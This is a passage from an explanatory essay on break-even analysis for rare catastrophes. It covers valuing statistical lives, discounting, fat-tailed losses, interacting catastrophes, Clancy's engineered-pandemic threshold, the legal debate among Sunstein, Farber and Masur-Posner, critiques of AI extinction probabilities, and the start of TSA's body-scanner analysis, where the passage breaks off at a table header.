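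A middle position is to give foreign deaths a lower VSL where people are poorer, because they can pay less for safety. HHS assumes that the VSL rises over time by the same percentage as income, while Robinson and colleagues prefer an estimate in which it rises by only about half that percentage. If an analyst applied these relationships across countries, and the victims abroad had a fifth of American incomes, each foreign death would be valued at $2.6 million or $6.1 million, and the break-even probability would be 0.23% or 0.13%, respectively.

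US agencies use the same value of a statistical life (VSL) for rich and poor Americans, mainly for reasons of fairness. An agency that applied a lower VSL to foreigners would have to explain why the fairness argument does not cover them. Using $13 million for everyone, however, would assume that people in poor countries would pay more for safety than they can afford.

### When a catastrophe would kill everyone

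At $13 million each, the deaths of all 340 million Americans come to $4.4 quadrillion, which is more than a century of US output at its present level and far more than the country's total wealth. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) points out that a VSL applied to a whole population can easily exceed the present value of all the output expected over the next 40 years. Typical VSL estimates are about seven times what a person will consume in a lifetime, so the total is about seven times what the whole population will ever consume.

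Such a sum doesn't describe what people would or could pay, because the VSL applies only to small risks. Martin and Pindyck expect people to pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death, but people can't pay more than they have, so someone with $2 million could not pay $13 million. The compensation a person would demand for accepting certain death may have no limit, but that is a different measure.

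For a cheap policy, however, the objection has little force. The invented rule costs each American about $6 a year. If it lowers everyone's yearly risk of death by 1 in 2.2 million, a VSL of $13 million implies that each would pay about $6. The $4.4 quadrillion appears only because the analyst multiplies everyone's combined payment by 2.2 million to get the loss, then divides by the same number. The economist Charles Jones similarly uses the VSL to value small reductions in existential risk from AI.

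The same arithmetic doesn't work for large changes in risk. By that arithmetic, a policy that lowered the yearly probability of everyone's death by one percentage point would be worth $130,000 a year to each American, or $44 trillion in total, which is more than the country produces in a year. Long before that point, people would value their remaining money more highly and pay less for each further reduction in risk.

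Economists can allow for this with a utility function, a formula that converts consumption into well-being and gives each additional dollar less weight as people get richer. The usual approach, as Martin and Pindyck describe it, sets the utility of death at zero. Suppose a person's utility is 8 − 1/w, where w is lifetime consumption and its current level is 1. Being alive is then worth 7, and the VSL for a tiny risk is seven times lifetime consumption, in line with typical estimates. To remove a probability p of death, the person would give up this share of lifetime consumption:

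7p / (1 + 7p)

To eliminate a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, people would give up 0.695% of their lifetime consumption, almost the same as the 0.7% found by multiplying the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the risk. For a 10% risk, the share is 41%, compared with 70% under the simple VSL calculation. For certain death, it is 88%, compared with 700%. A program that took half of everyone's lifetime consumption would therefore need to lower the risk by 14 percentage points to break even, twice the 7 points that the simple calculation gives. For a program that took 1%, the two answers are nearly identical.

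Choosing the shape of the function requires judgment. Martin and Pindyck criticize versions that treat death merely as the loss of the utility a person would have had. In their example, utility is −1/w, so losing three quarters of one's consumption lowers utility by 3, while death counts as a loss of only 1. Adding 8 to the function makes death the larger loss in this example, but anyone left with less than an eighth of current consumption would still count as worse off than dead.

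Martin and Pindyck instead use the VSL to convert deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption. With mid-range estimates of the VSL and cautious assumptions about pandemics, they find that society should be willing to give up more than 10% of its consumption every year to eliminate the threat of pandemics. In a country that consumes $20 trillion a year, that would be at least $2 trillion. A $2 billion program would break even if it removed about a thousandth of the threat. That thousandth is a required effectiveness, not a break-even probability, because the model takes the frequency and severity of pandemics as inputs. To find a probability, an analyst would have to vary the assumed frequency until the willingness to pay for the program equaled its cost.

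### Losses a century away

The discount rate has a greater effect than any choice of VSL when a loss is far in the future. Suppose a government can spend $2 billion today to lower the probability that the $2 trillion accident happens in a given year a century from now. At a 3% discount rate, the loss has a present value of $104 billion, and the spending breaks even if it lowers the probability by 1.9 percentage points. At 7%, the present value is $2.3 billion and the required reduction is 87 percentage points. If the program removes 20% of the risk, the break-even probability is 9.6% at the lower rate. At the higher rate it is above 400%, so the program cannot break even even if the accident is certain to happen without it.

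Incomes will probably rise over the century, and the VSL with them. HHS projects real growth of 1.117% a year, which would raise the VSL from $13 million to $39 million after a hundred years. If the other damage stays at $700 billion, the required reduction falls to 0.83 points at a 3% discount rate and 37 points at 7%. An analyst who discounts future deaths at the full rate but keeps the VSL at its present level therefore overstates the break-even figure by a factor of more than two.

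The usual defense of discounting is that a government could invest the $2 billion and leave later generations with more money to protect themselves or repair the damage. This argument is persuasive for lost buildings but less so for deaths, especially if no one would survive to inherit the investment. Before accounting for any growth in the VSL, one death now counts as much as 19 deaths a century from now at a 3% discount rate, and as much as 868 at 7%.

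### Kent's critique of the collider assessments

The physicist Adrian Kent considered the effect of counting future lives in full. In 1999, a few people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which was about to open at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or large numbers of stars. They used this to calculate upper limits on the risk over the collider's ten years of operation. One group's main limit was 2 in 100 million, while the other's ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious its assumptions were.

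Both groups initially presented these limits as reassuring by themselves. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied them by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get expected deaths. A risk of 2 in 100 million gives 120 expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 gives 60,000. Kent argued that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk-averse society should consider a risk of global catastrophe with the same expected deaths at least as bad. The second group withdrew its reassuring remarks after he objected.

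These are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. The astronomical evidence is compatible with a risk of zero, and both groups also had strong theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets do not exist. Kent asked only whether the bounds would be low enough without those theoretical reasons.

Kent then compared them with a British standard for nuclear waste, which limited the yearly probability of certain accidents to 1 in a million. Such an accident might kill about five people. Applying the same limit on expected deaths to 6 billion people gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 1 in a million billion. Kent next assumed that humanity could survive for the billion years that Earth has left, with 10 billion people alive at a time, each living 100 years. Extinction would then prevent 10¹⁷ lives, 10 million times the present population, and the tolerable risk would fall to 10⁻²² a year.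 Kent saw no good reason to value an unknown future person less than an unknown person today, though he conceded that it is unclear who suffers the loss when people are never born.

Kent borrowed a safety standard and left out the benefits of the experiment, so neither figure is a break-even probability. Suppose RHIC's discoveries were worth $1 billion more than it cost. At $10 million per death, the deaths of 6 billion people would be a loss of $60 quadrillion, and canceling the collider would break even at a risk of 1.7 in 100 million over the ten years. That is more than a million times higher than Kent's stricter standard for the present population, and very close to the main limit he found inadequate. Counting 10¹⁷ future lives at the same value would lower the break-even risk to about 10⁻¹⁵.

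Kent partly accepted this criticism, acknowledging that basic research might lead to discoveries that save many future lives, and that even a small probability of this could offset a small probability of catastrophe. If an analyst counts 10¹⁷ future lives as lost in a catastrophe, then a 1 in a million chance that the research will save a millionth of that number counts as an expected benefit of 100,000 lives. The break-even risk then depends on the probability of that benefit, which is tiny and no easier to estimate than the tiny probability of catastrophe.

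Other scientists proposed accepting any artificial extinction risk smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. This would remove the need to put a value on future lives, but Kent objected that an unavoidable natural risk does not justify adding an avoidable one. A company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

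Discounting removes almost all of the effect of future people. Suppose the invented rule protects the US population from extinction, and that 1% of the population is replaced every year, as it would be if everyone lived to 100. Extinction would prevent 3.4 million new lives a year. At $13 million each and a discount rate of 3%, future lives add about $1.5 quadrillion to the original $4.4 quadrillion. The required risk reduction falls only from 1 in 2.2 million to 1 in 2.9 million. With no discounting and Kent's billion years, it falls to about 1 in 22 trillion. How to discount future lives is a major ethical decision, and an analyst who reports only one of these figures makes it without telling the reader.

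### When the expected loss has no limit

Kent's total is finite, but Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that under some conditions the expected loss from a catastrophe has no upper limit. He called this the "dismal theorem". If scientists have limited data on how widely outcomes can vary, the probabilities they assign to extreme outcomes fall only slowly as the outcomes get worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. Weitzman combined the fat tail with a standard utility function in which the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

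To see how these assumptions work together, let utility be −1/w again, with current consumption at 1. Suppose consumption has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling to a tenth of its current level, a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling to a hundredth, and so on, with each step ten times less likely. The utility losses are 9, 99, 999 and so on, each about ten times the previous one. Every step therefore adds about 0.01 to the expected loss, and the total keeps growing as the analyst includes worse outcomes. If each step were a hundred times less likely instead, the total would settle at about 0.01.

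If the expected loss is unlimited, the break-even probability is zero. Any policy that removes even a small fixed share of the risk is then justified at any affordable cost. So is every competing policy, which means the calculation can't help choose between them. If the policy also has a small chance of causing an equally extreme catastrophe, its expected benefit and expected harm are both infinite, and the net benefit is undefined.

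Critics have mainly attacked the utility function. William Nordhaus, in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), argued that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about both the tail and people's aversion to near-total losses. Those assumptions would require society to give up almost everything to remove a tiny risk of extinction from an asteroid, which no society does. Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), showed that if the value of additional consumption has an upper limit, the expected loss is finite even with a fat tail. A thin tail can then sometimes justify more spending than a fat one. Kenneth Arrow and Marcel Priebsch have proposed a utility function that is bounded at every level of consumption.

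Weitzman did not recommend unlimited spending. He accepted that the loss must have some limit, perhaps an equivalent of the VSL for civilization as a whole, and argued that the results of a cost-benefit analysis could depend heavily on where the analyst sets it, as they do in the example. If the analyst stops when consumption has fallen to a thousandth of its current level, the expected loss is about 0.029. Stopping at a millionth doubles the expected loss to 0.059 and halves the break-even effectiveness of any policy whose cost is small. Analysts who report a break-even figure for a fat-tailed risk should therefore state the worst outcome they included, and preferably give results for several such limits.

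### Several catastrophes at once

Break-even analysis normally tests one policy against one threat. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that this can give the wrong answer when the policies are large enough to affect the whole economy. In their simplest example, two catastrophes, such as a pandemic and a nuclear attack, are certain to happen in the future unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. With utility of −1/w, society would give up 40% of its consumption, now and in the future, to prevent either one. It would give up only 60% to prevent both, because each further sacrifice hurts more when people have less left.

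Suppose preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Considered separately, both projects are worth doing, because society would give up 40% of consumption for either one. But after paying to prevent the pandemic, society would give up only 33% of its remaining consumption to prevent the nuclear attack. Preventing exactly one is therefore best, though preventing both is better than preventing neither.

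The example yields a break-even probability if the nuclear attack is treated as uncertain. If society does nothing about the pandemic, spending 35% of consumption to prevent the attack breaks even at an attack probability of 81%. If society has already paid to prevent the pandemic, the same spending would not be worthwhile even if the attack were certain. An analyst who ignores other policies can therefore set the break-even probability too low.

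Other threats can also lower the break-even probability. If a pandemic is also coming, society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent a nuclear attack that is otherwise certain, compared with 33% without the pandemic. This is because people who expect to be poorer place more value on avoiding a further loss. Martin and Pindyck find this effect whenever people are sufficiently averse to risk. In their 2019 model, pandemics and economic disasters likewise each make preventing the other more valuable.

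Starting with the worst threat and working down the list can miss the best set of catastrophes to prevent. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, the benefits of preventing one catastrophe far exceed the cost, while the benefits of preventing each of two others exceed it only moderately. Preventing the first is the best choice if society can prevent only one, but the best plan overall is to prevent the other two and not the first. Martin and Pindyck also applied their method to seven threats, including pandemics, climate change, nuclear terrorism and earthquakes. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* describes how the best set to prevent depended on people's risk aversion and patience.

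The hypothetical rule costs $2 billion, or 0.01% of consumption in a $20 trillion economy, which is far too little for these interactions to matter by itself. But a thousand such rules would cost 10% of consumption, and the break-even probability for the next one would then have to reflect what society had already spent on the others.

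## Judging whether the real risk exceeds the break-even value

A break-even probability is how high a risk would have to be to justify a policy, and officials can calculate it without knowing how high the risk is. The hypothetical rule that costs $2 billion a year and removes 20% of the risk of a $2 trillion accident breaks even at 0.5% a year, and would do so even if the accident were physically impossible. Officials therefore have to compare the 0.5% with evidence about how likely the accident is. That evidence may put the risk clearly above the threshold, clearly below it, or on either side depending on whom they believe.

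### Evidence to set against the threshold

Historical frequency is the most obvious figure to compare with the break-even value, though it is weak evidence for rare events. Suppose the industry has operated for 60 years without the accident. If the true risk were 4.9% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of such a record, so at the usual 95% level of confidence it rules out only risks above 4.9%. Ruling out risks above 0.5% in the same way would take about 600 years without the accident. Analysts can lengthen the record by adding similar industries abroad, provided the foreign plants are about as dangerous as those at home.

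They can also break the accident into steps. If a serious leak happens once every five years, and engineers think 1 leak in 50 would grow into the disaster, the yearly risk is 0.4% and the rule narrowly fails. The frequency of leaks comes from records, but the 1 in 50 is a judgment. If the engineers had said 1 in 25, the risk would be 0.8% and the rule would pass.

Theory or physical evidence sometimes puts a bound on the probability of a catastrophe. Physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider, for example, used evidence from cosmic rays to bound its risk. A bound settles the decision only if it rules out every probability on one side of the break-even value. An upper bound of 0.1% would be enough to reject the invented rule, and a lower bound of 1% would be enough to adopt it, but an upper bound of 3% is compatible with either decision.

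When nobody can derive a bound, officials usually ask specialists for estimates. If these run from 1% to 5%, the rule passes whichever specialist is right. If they run from 0.01% to 0.2%, it fails. If they run from 0.06% to 3%, they don't settle the question, and officials can look for more evidence or change the policy. Changing the policy is often easier than finding out how likely an unprecedented accident is. For example, a cheaper version that removed the same share of the risk for $200 million would break even at 0.05%, below every estimate in that last range.

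Officials can also compare the risk with similar ones that the government already regulates. Suppose it requires dam safety precautions that are worth their cost only if the yearly risk of failure is at least 0.2%. If engineers consider the industrial accident at least as likely as a dam failure, rejecting a rule with the same threshold would be inconsistent. This comparison provides no evidence about how likely the accident is, and the earlier decision may have been a mistake.

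### Clancy's threshold for engineered pandemics

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy makes such a comparison for science as a whole. He examines whether faster scientific progress is still worthwhile if it also enables people to engineer worse pandemics. He assumes that new biological capabilities will eventually begin a dangerous period he calls the "time of perils". His annual risk, d, is the additional probability that an average person will die in a given year of that period because of those capabilities.

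This d differs from the baseline risk p because it weights the probability of a pandemic by the share of people it would kill. A pandemic with a yearly probability of 1% that would kill 10% of humanity contributes 0.1% to d.

Clancy finds the break-even value by comparing the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. The pause delays improvements in income and health, but it also delays the time of perils. He solves for the d at which these two effects cancel out and gets 0.16%. The pause would do more good than harm only if d is above that value.

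A simplified calculation, with inputs chosen to reproduce his result, shows how a figure of this size can arise. Suppose that a year of science brings gains in income and health worth 0.32% of income in every later year, and that a year of life is worth twice a year's income. If entering the dangerous period a year earlier kills a share d of the population, and that loss lasts as long as the gains do, the loss is worth 2d of income in every later year. The loss equals the gains when 2d is 0.32%, so the break-even d is 0.16%.

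Clancy took his estimates of the actual risk from a large forecasting tournament. Its participants included specialists in the relevant fields and "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in earlier contests. The table converts the figures into average deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people, and into how often a pandemic that kills 10% of humanity would have to occur to produce the same d.

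| | Annual risk d | Average deaths per year | Equivalent pandemics killing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even value | 0.16% | 13 million | One every 60 years or so |
| Domain experts | 0.0385% | 3.2 million | One every 260 years |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 170,000 | One every 4,800 years |

The threshold is about 76 times the superforecasters' estimate and about 4 times the domain experts'. Both estimates therefore imply that science as a whole is worth continuing. However, they differ by a factor of 18, and if the domain experts' estimate were too low by that factor, d would be about 0.7%, well above the threshold. Readers can treat the comparison as settled if they trust the superforecasters, but relying on the domain experts means considering whether their estimate could be too low by a factor of four.

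For a narrower policy, the same forecasts could leave the decision unsettled. Suppose a government could pause only the research that creates the danger, and that this research supplied 5% of the benefits of science. The break-even value would fall to 0.008%. The domain experts' estimate is nearly five times that value, and the superforecasters' is about a quarter of it, so the decision would depend on which group was right.

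Clancy's favorable result also sets aside the possibility that an engineered pandemic ends advanced civilization. When he includes it, the answer depends on which forecasts he uses and how much he values the distant future. In the tournament, domain experts put the probability that engineered pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and superforecasters put it at 0.01%. The break-even calculation can't produce a clear answer when forecasts differ by a factor of 100 and nobody can agree how to value the loss.

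### Sunstein's defense and Farber's doubts

American legal scholars have debated what an agency may conclude from such a comparison. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein 2014) is the best-known defense of break-even analysis, written after Sunstein ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012. He defends the method mainly because it keeps attention on a rule's consequences when the data for a full analysis are missing. It also makes an agency state the assumptions its decision depends on, so others can challenge them now and test them later. In *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, he accepts that the method falls short of full cost-benefit analysis because it leaves out important variables.

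Sunstein thinks the method works best when an agency can put a lower or upper bound on the benefits. In his example, a company needs to charge $800 a month for its apartments to make a profit. It doesn't know what they will rent for, but it knows that worse apartments nearby rent for $900, so it should go ahead. When an agency has no such bounds, he suggests comparing the benefit with others that agencies have already valued. The VSL, for instance, can serve as a ceiling for the value of preventing a nonfatal injury. If neither approach works, the agency can offer only what he calls a conditional justification, a statement of what would have to be true for the rule to be worth its cost.

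Sunstein applied this to a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in cars. The rule's measured benefits fell about $200 million short of its costs, and the Department of Transportation cited unquantified benefits but did not do a break-even calculation. Sunstein suggested valuing the greater ease of driving and parking at $30 a car, which would add $180 million in benefits if the rule affected 6 million cars. Some research also suggested that parents value a young child's life at $18 million, about twice the standard figure at the time. With rough values for these benefits, it is much easier to judge whether they are worth $200 million.

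Comparisons of this kind help less with catastrophes. The VSL can help an analyst value an injury, but it contains no information about the probability of a terrorist attack. Sunstein's case therefore rests mainly on finding bounds, which he admits may be unavailable. He considers a financial rule that might cost between $300 million and $5 billion and is meant to prevent a crisis that might cost between $150 billion and $51 trillion. The rule would have to lower the probability of a crisis by 1 in 30 at the highest cost and smallest loss, but by only 1 in 170,000 at the lowest cost and largest loss. Sunstein concedes that in some such cases even a break-even calculation may be a pretense of knowledge that regulators lack.

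Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that agencies can set reliable bounds. Agencies turn to break-even analysis because they are too uncertain to give a single estimate, and he sees little reason to expect their high and low estimates to be much better. Officials who work together may come to share the same assumptions, discount distant losses too heavily, or treat a small risk as zero because nothing has gone wrong yet. As examples, he cites officials' failure to anticipate that terrorists might use airliners as weapons or that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown. A bound that leaves out such possibilities can make a dangerous risk appear well below the break-even value.

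Officials can misjudge a rule even when they know about unlikely but very high values of the risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk of the invented accident is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The risk is probably below the break-even value of 0.5%, and an official who considered only that would reject the rule. But the average risk is 1.09%, so the rule has an expected benefit of about $4.4 billion a year against a cost of $2 billion. Farber points out that asking whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point gives the wrong answer in such cases.

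Farber is equally skeptical of Sunstein's comparisons between values. The VSL comes from the wages workers demand for riskier jobs, while the value of protecting sea otters depends on tourism, ecology and people's concern for animals. He calls this "comparing the weight of an apple with the color of an orange". Any error in the VSL would also spread to every rule that used it as a benchmark. He sees no reason to prefer officials' intuitions about such values to a bus driver's or a schoolteacher's, and thinks careful surveys of the public might do better.

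When the probability is uncertain, Farber suggests methods that use the whole range of estimates. One takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases, and a more cautious decision maker gives the worst case a larger weight. If estimates for the invented accident run from 0.01% to 2%, the rule is worth adopting when the worst case gets a weight of more than about 25%. The argument is then about how cautious to be instead of about the probability, and facts can't settle what the weight should be. This method improves on a bare threshold by making officials consider the extreme cases and reveal how cautious they are being. Farber notes that the two methods give the same answer when all the estimates are on the same side of the threshold.

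He also mentions qualitative alternatives, such as describing several possible futures without assigning probabilities, and using a statute's goals to decide close cases. For example, Congress told the EPA to set air quality standards with a margin of safety, which suggests it wanted doubts resolved in favor of protection. Farber worries that a break-even figure can make such a political choice look like a technical result. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) discusses the related view that combining measured and unmeasured effects is a value judgment for the president and his appointees. It accepts that they have the final say and considers whether analysts can help them.

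Neither side has shown that its preferred method leads to better decisions. Farber notes that Sunstein offers no experiments and no follow-up studies of whether the predicted benefits appeared, but he calls his own conclusions tentative. His strongest points are about how agencies use the threshold. An agency that publishes its full range of estimates, including the unlikely high ones, avoids much of the problem with bounds.

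### Estimating the unknown instead

Other critics think agencies should put more effort into estimating what they don't know. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, considers break-even analysis useful but second-best, because an actual estimate of the benefit tells officials far more. He argues that "unquantifiable" benefits are those that nobody has quantified yet. Economists once thought it was impossible to estimate the VSL or the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, and government funding helped them estimate both. He supports break-even analysis as long as it doesn't divert money and attention from such research.

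Both of his examples are prices, which economists can estimate from how people behave or from models of damage. More research may do less to narrow down the probability of an event that has never happened. It can still help answer narrower questions, such as how often leaks occur or whether a safety valve works. Those answers may be enough to show whether the risk is above or below the threshold, even if its exact value remains unknown.

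Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, call the break-even calculation "idle". They examined all 106 major rules that US agencies issued from 2010 through 2013 and found only two with fully quantified costs and benefits. They argue that an agency that decides unmeasured benefits are large enough must already have a rough estimate in mind. They think the agency should publish that estimate and say how confident it is, so that others can evaluate it.

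In their example, a safety official suspects that a chemical causes cancer, and protective masks would cost $1 million. There are no good studies of its effects on people, but she has decades of experience with similar substances. When required to state her beliefs, she estimates that 100 workers will be exposed, that each has a 1% chance of dying of cancer, and that half will have ten headaches a year, each worth $20 to avoid. With a VSL of $6 million, the benefits come to $6.01 million. A break-even analysis would have shown that the masks pay for themselves if each worker's chance of dying of cancer is at least about 0.17%, but not that the official believed the chance was six times higher.

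Masur and Posner recognize that officials could invent numbers to justify rules they already want. They propose requiring agencies to revisit their guesses after a set period, such as one or five years, and having OIRA check how accurate the guesses were. Officials would then have a record to defend, and OIRA could give less weight to agencies that often had to revise their guesses.

This works well for headaches but poorly for catastrophes. Suppose an agency gives equal weight to the two groups of specialists in the first example, who put the yearly risk of the accident at 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Its estimate is the average, 0.50%. After five years without an accident, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, lowers the estimate only to 0.49%. If the safety rule breaks even at 0.2%, it would take almost 140 years without an accident for the estimate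 to fall below that threshold. Near misses and engineering tests could change the estimate much faster, so a review should concentrate on those.

Masur and Posner are right that an estimate contains more information than a threshold, and agencies need it to decide how strict a rule should be. The invented rule is the best choice if the baseline risk is between 0.5% and 1.5%, and its stricter version is better above 1.5%. An official who knows only that the risk exceeds 0.5% can't choose between them. Farber makes a similar criticism of the Justice Department's break-even test for its standards against prison rape. The standards passed so easily that commenters asked for stronger ones, but the department refused. Farber argues that the test made it easier to treat the decision as a choice between the proposed standards and none.

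But the threshold can still reveal agreement, a use that Masur and Posner undervalue. Specialists who disagree about the exact risk may all agree that it is above 0.5%. An agency that published only its own best guess would hide that agreement and invite a dispute about a number that doesn't affect the decision.

### Whether the method avoids subjective probability

Officials must judge how likely a catastrophe is when they decide whether to adopt a policy, even if they use break-even analysis. Supporters sometimes recommend the method because it requires no guess about that probability, but only the calculation can be done without one. Officials who accept the stated loss and effectiveness of the invented rule are treating the risk as at least 0.5% a year if they adopt it because they think it is worth its cost, and as lower if they reject it as too expensive. Waiting for more evidence may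 be sensible if the delay is short, but during the delay people face the same risk as if the rule had been rejected.

Judging whether the risk exceeds 0.5% is easier than estimating it, because an official can believe that it does without deciding whether the risk is 1% or 10%. The judgment also depends on the other inputs, so someone who believes the rule would remove 40% of the risk can consistently support it at a baseline risk of 0.3%. An agency may also act for reasons unrelated to expected value, such as a legal duty or a concern for fairness, in which case its decision is weak evidence of its view of the probability.

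Richard Posner, a federal judge and the father of Masur's co-author Eric Posner, turned this reasoning into a method he called "inverse cost-benefit analysis" in *Catastrophe* (2004). It divides what a government spends on preventing a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause, which gives the probability implied by the spending. If a government spent $20 million a year on preventing the $2 trillion accident, the implied probability would be 1 in 100,000. If its own engineers put the risk at 0.3%, they could ask why the government spends as though the risk were 300 times smaller.

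C/L is the break-even risk reduction, so it equals the implied baseline risk only if the spending would remove the whole risk. A government that agreed with the engineers could reasonably spend only $20 million if the available measures would remove just 1/300 of the risk. Low spending can therefore mean that officials think the risk is small, that they know of no useful measures to fund, or that they have never considered the risk.

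A government's decisions about particular measures reveal more about the risk it assumes than its total spending does. Suppose a government adopts the hypothetical rule but rejects the stricter version. If it accepts the stated loss and effectiveness and considers only costs and benefits, it is treating the baseline risk as between 0.5% and 1.5%. Critics can compare that range with what its officials say in public. If the two conflict, something is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show whether the spending or the official estimate should change.

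### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using such probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters have no sound way to estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In their view, forecasters lack both a suitable set of past cases from which to calculate a frequency and a well-tested theory like the physics astronomers use to calculate whether an asteroid will hit Earth. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill at estimating very small probabilities.

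The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 0 if the event doesn't happen. Someone who forecasts 1% for an event whose true probability is 0.01% will almost always get a penalty of 0.0001, compared with practically zero for the correct forecast. A forecaster could therefore overestimate rare dangers a hundredfold for years and still have an excellent record. The same problem affects Masur and Posner's proposal to check agencies' guesses against what later happens.

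Break-even analysis answers part of this objection. Calculating the threshold doesn't require a probability of extinction, and the threshold is sometimes so extreme that a rough judgment of the risk is enough. If a policy would be worth its cost only at a 90% probability of catastrophe, officials can reject it without deciding whether a forecast of 1% is better than one of 10%. It is harder to justify adopting a policy this way. An analyst can lower the threshold to 1 in 10 million by assuming a large enough loss, but Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody has a sound basis for saying the risk exceeds even that. When the threshold falls in the middle of the disputed range, the decision depends on the estimates they distrust. This may be true of many AI policies, because published estimates of the risk differ by large factors.

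Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. The side benefits of these policies cover their cost, so justifying them doesn't require estimating the probability of catastrophe. That is a good reason to adopt them first, but it doesn't settle what to do about policies that cost more than their side benefits are worth. If a government rejects all of the latter on expected-value grounds, it is treating the risk as below each policy's break-even value.

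They also argue, without relying on expected value, that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, those who want a burdensome restriction have to justify it to the people it burdens, and a personal probability is not enough. Sunstein considers a similar presumption against regulation and finds it arbitrary when the possible benefits are very large, since people sensibly buy insurance without knowing the odds. But people buy insurance voluntarily, whereas a government makes others pay for its precautions. Break-even analysis can't resolve this disagreement about the burden of proof, though it can show how large a risk each side is asking the other to accept or disregard.

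### How agencies and advocates misuse the figure

The most common misuse of break-even analysis is to publish a threshold without comparing it with anything. The Justice Department calculated that its prison standards, which cost about $470 million a year, would break even if they protected 1,671 people a year from rape or sexual abuse, less than 1% of all victims. Sunstein thought the approach reasonable but said the department should have explained why it expected to protect at least that many. Even 1% effectiveness isn't guaranteed, because some regulations achieve nothing. Evidence from prisons that had already tried similar measures would have made the conclusion much stronger.

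A very small threshold can also make the comparison seem unnecessary. In one of Sunstein's simplified cases, the US Transportation Security Administration wants airport scanners that cost $900 million. It argues that they are justified even if they are very unlikely to prevent an attack, because a single attack could cost far more. If the $900 million is a yearly cost and an attack would cost $90 billion, the scanners have to prevent one attack every 100 years to break even. Whether they would depends on how often terrorists try, how many of them other security measures already stop, and whether the rest would simply choose another target, none of which can be inferred from the size of the loss.

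The choice of time unit can make the same threshold look small or large. A break-even probability of 0.5% a year equals about 1 in 73,000 a day or 39% over a century. An advocate of the invented rule can quote the daily figure and an opponent the figure for the century, and both will be correct. Sunstein gives a similar warning about costs. The Justice Department divided the cost of making some toilets accessible to wheelchair users by the number of visits and got $2.20, which seems trivial but adds up to $1,320 a year for someone who makes 600 visits.

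Analysts can also get the answer they want by choosing the scenario. If a supporter of the invented rule replaces the $2 trillion accident with one that does $20 trillion of damage, the break-even probability falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. The lower threshold applies only to the larger accident, which is presumably less likely. The engineers' 0.3% estimate is for the smaller accident, so comparing it with the 0.05% threshold would make a failing rule appear to pass by a factor of six. An opponent can do the reverse by choosing a minor accident and ignoring the chance of a worse one.

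Readers can check for this problem by asking whether the probability and the loss describe the same event, and whether the analyst has reported results for milder and more severe versions of that event. An agency could prevent much of the problem by choosing its scenarios before calculating the threshold and stating in advance what evidence would lead it to reject the rule.

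## Break-even analysis in US terrorism and cybersecurity rules

Most official US break-even analyses of rare, deliberate disasters come from the Department of Homeland Security, which writes rules against attacks whose frequency nobody can estimate well. For its rules on airport body scanners and on cybersecurity for pipelines and railroads, the department calculated how many attacks each rule would have to prevent to justify its cost, but published no estimate of how many it would prevent. For a third rule, on reporting cyber incidents, it described the benefits in words.

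### Airport body scanners

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, began installing body scanners in 2008. The scanners can find nonmetallic explosives under clothing, which metal detectors miss. In 2011 a federal appeals court ordered TSA to invite public comment on them. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns for less regulation, TSA had argued that its decision was merely procedural, but the court disagreed because the decision bound the public. TSA published a proposal in 2013 and the final rule in 2016.

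TSA's proposal had no break-even analysis. TSA wrote that the chance of a successful attack generally fell as it deployed scanners, but it kept the results classified. The Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, replied that TSA should state how far the chance had fallen or, "at a minimum", provide a break-even analysis. Its *Regulatory Report Card* (2013) gave the proposal 3 out of 5 for its analysis of benefits and 2 out of 5 for costs.

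TSA added a break-even analysis to its final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016). The rule puts the cost of the scanners at $204.57 million a year, more than half of it for staff. In each of TSA's five scenarios, a passenger detonates a bomb that destroys the plane and kills everyone on board. The loss is the price of the aircraft, the cost of the emergency response and $9.1 million for each death, which was the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life at the time. Dividing the loss by the yearly cost gives the number of years within which the scanners must avert one attack to break even.

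| Aircraft | Passengers and crew when full | Average occupancy | Loss | One attack averted every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
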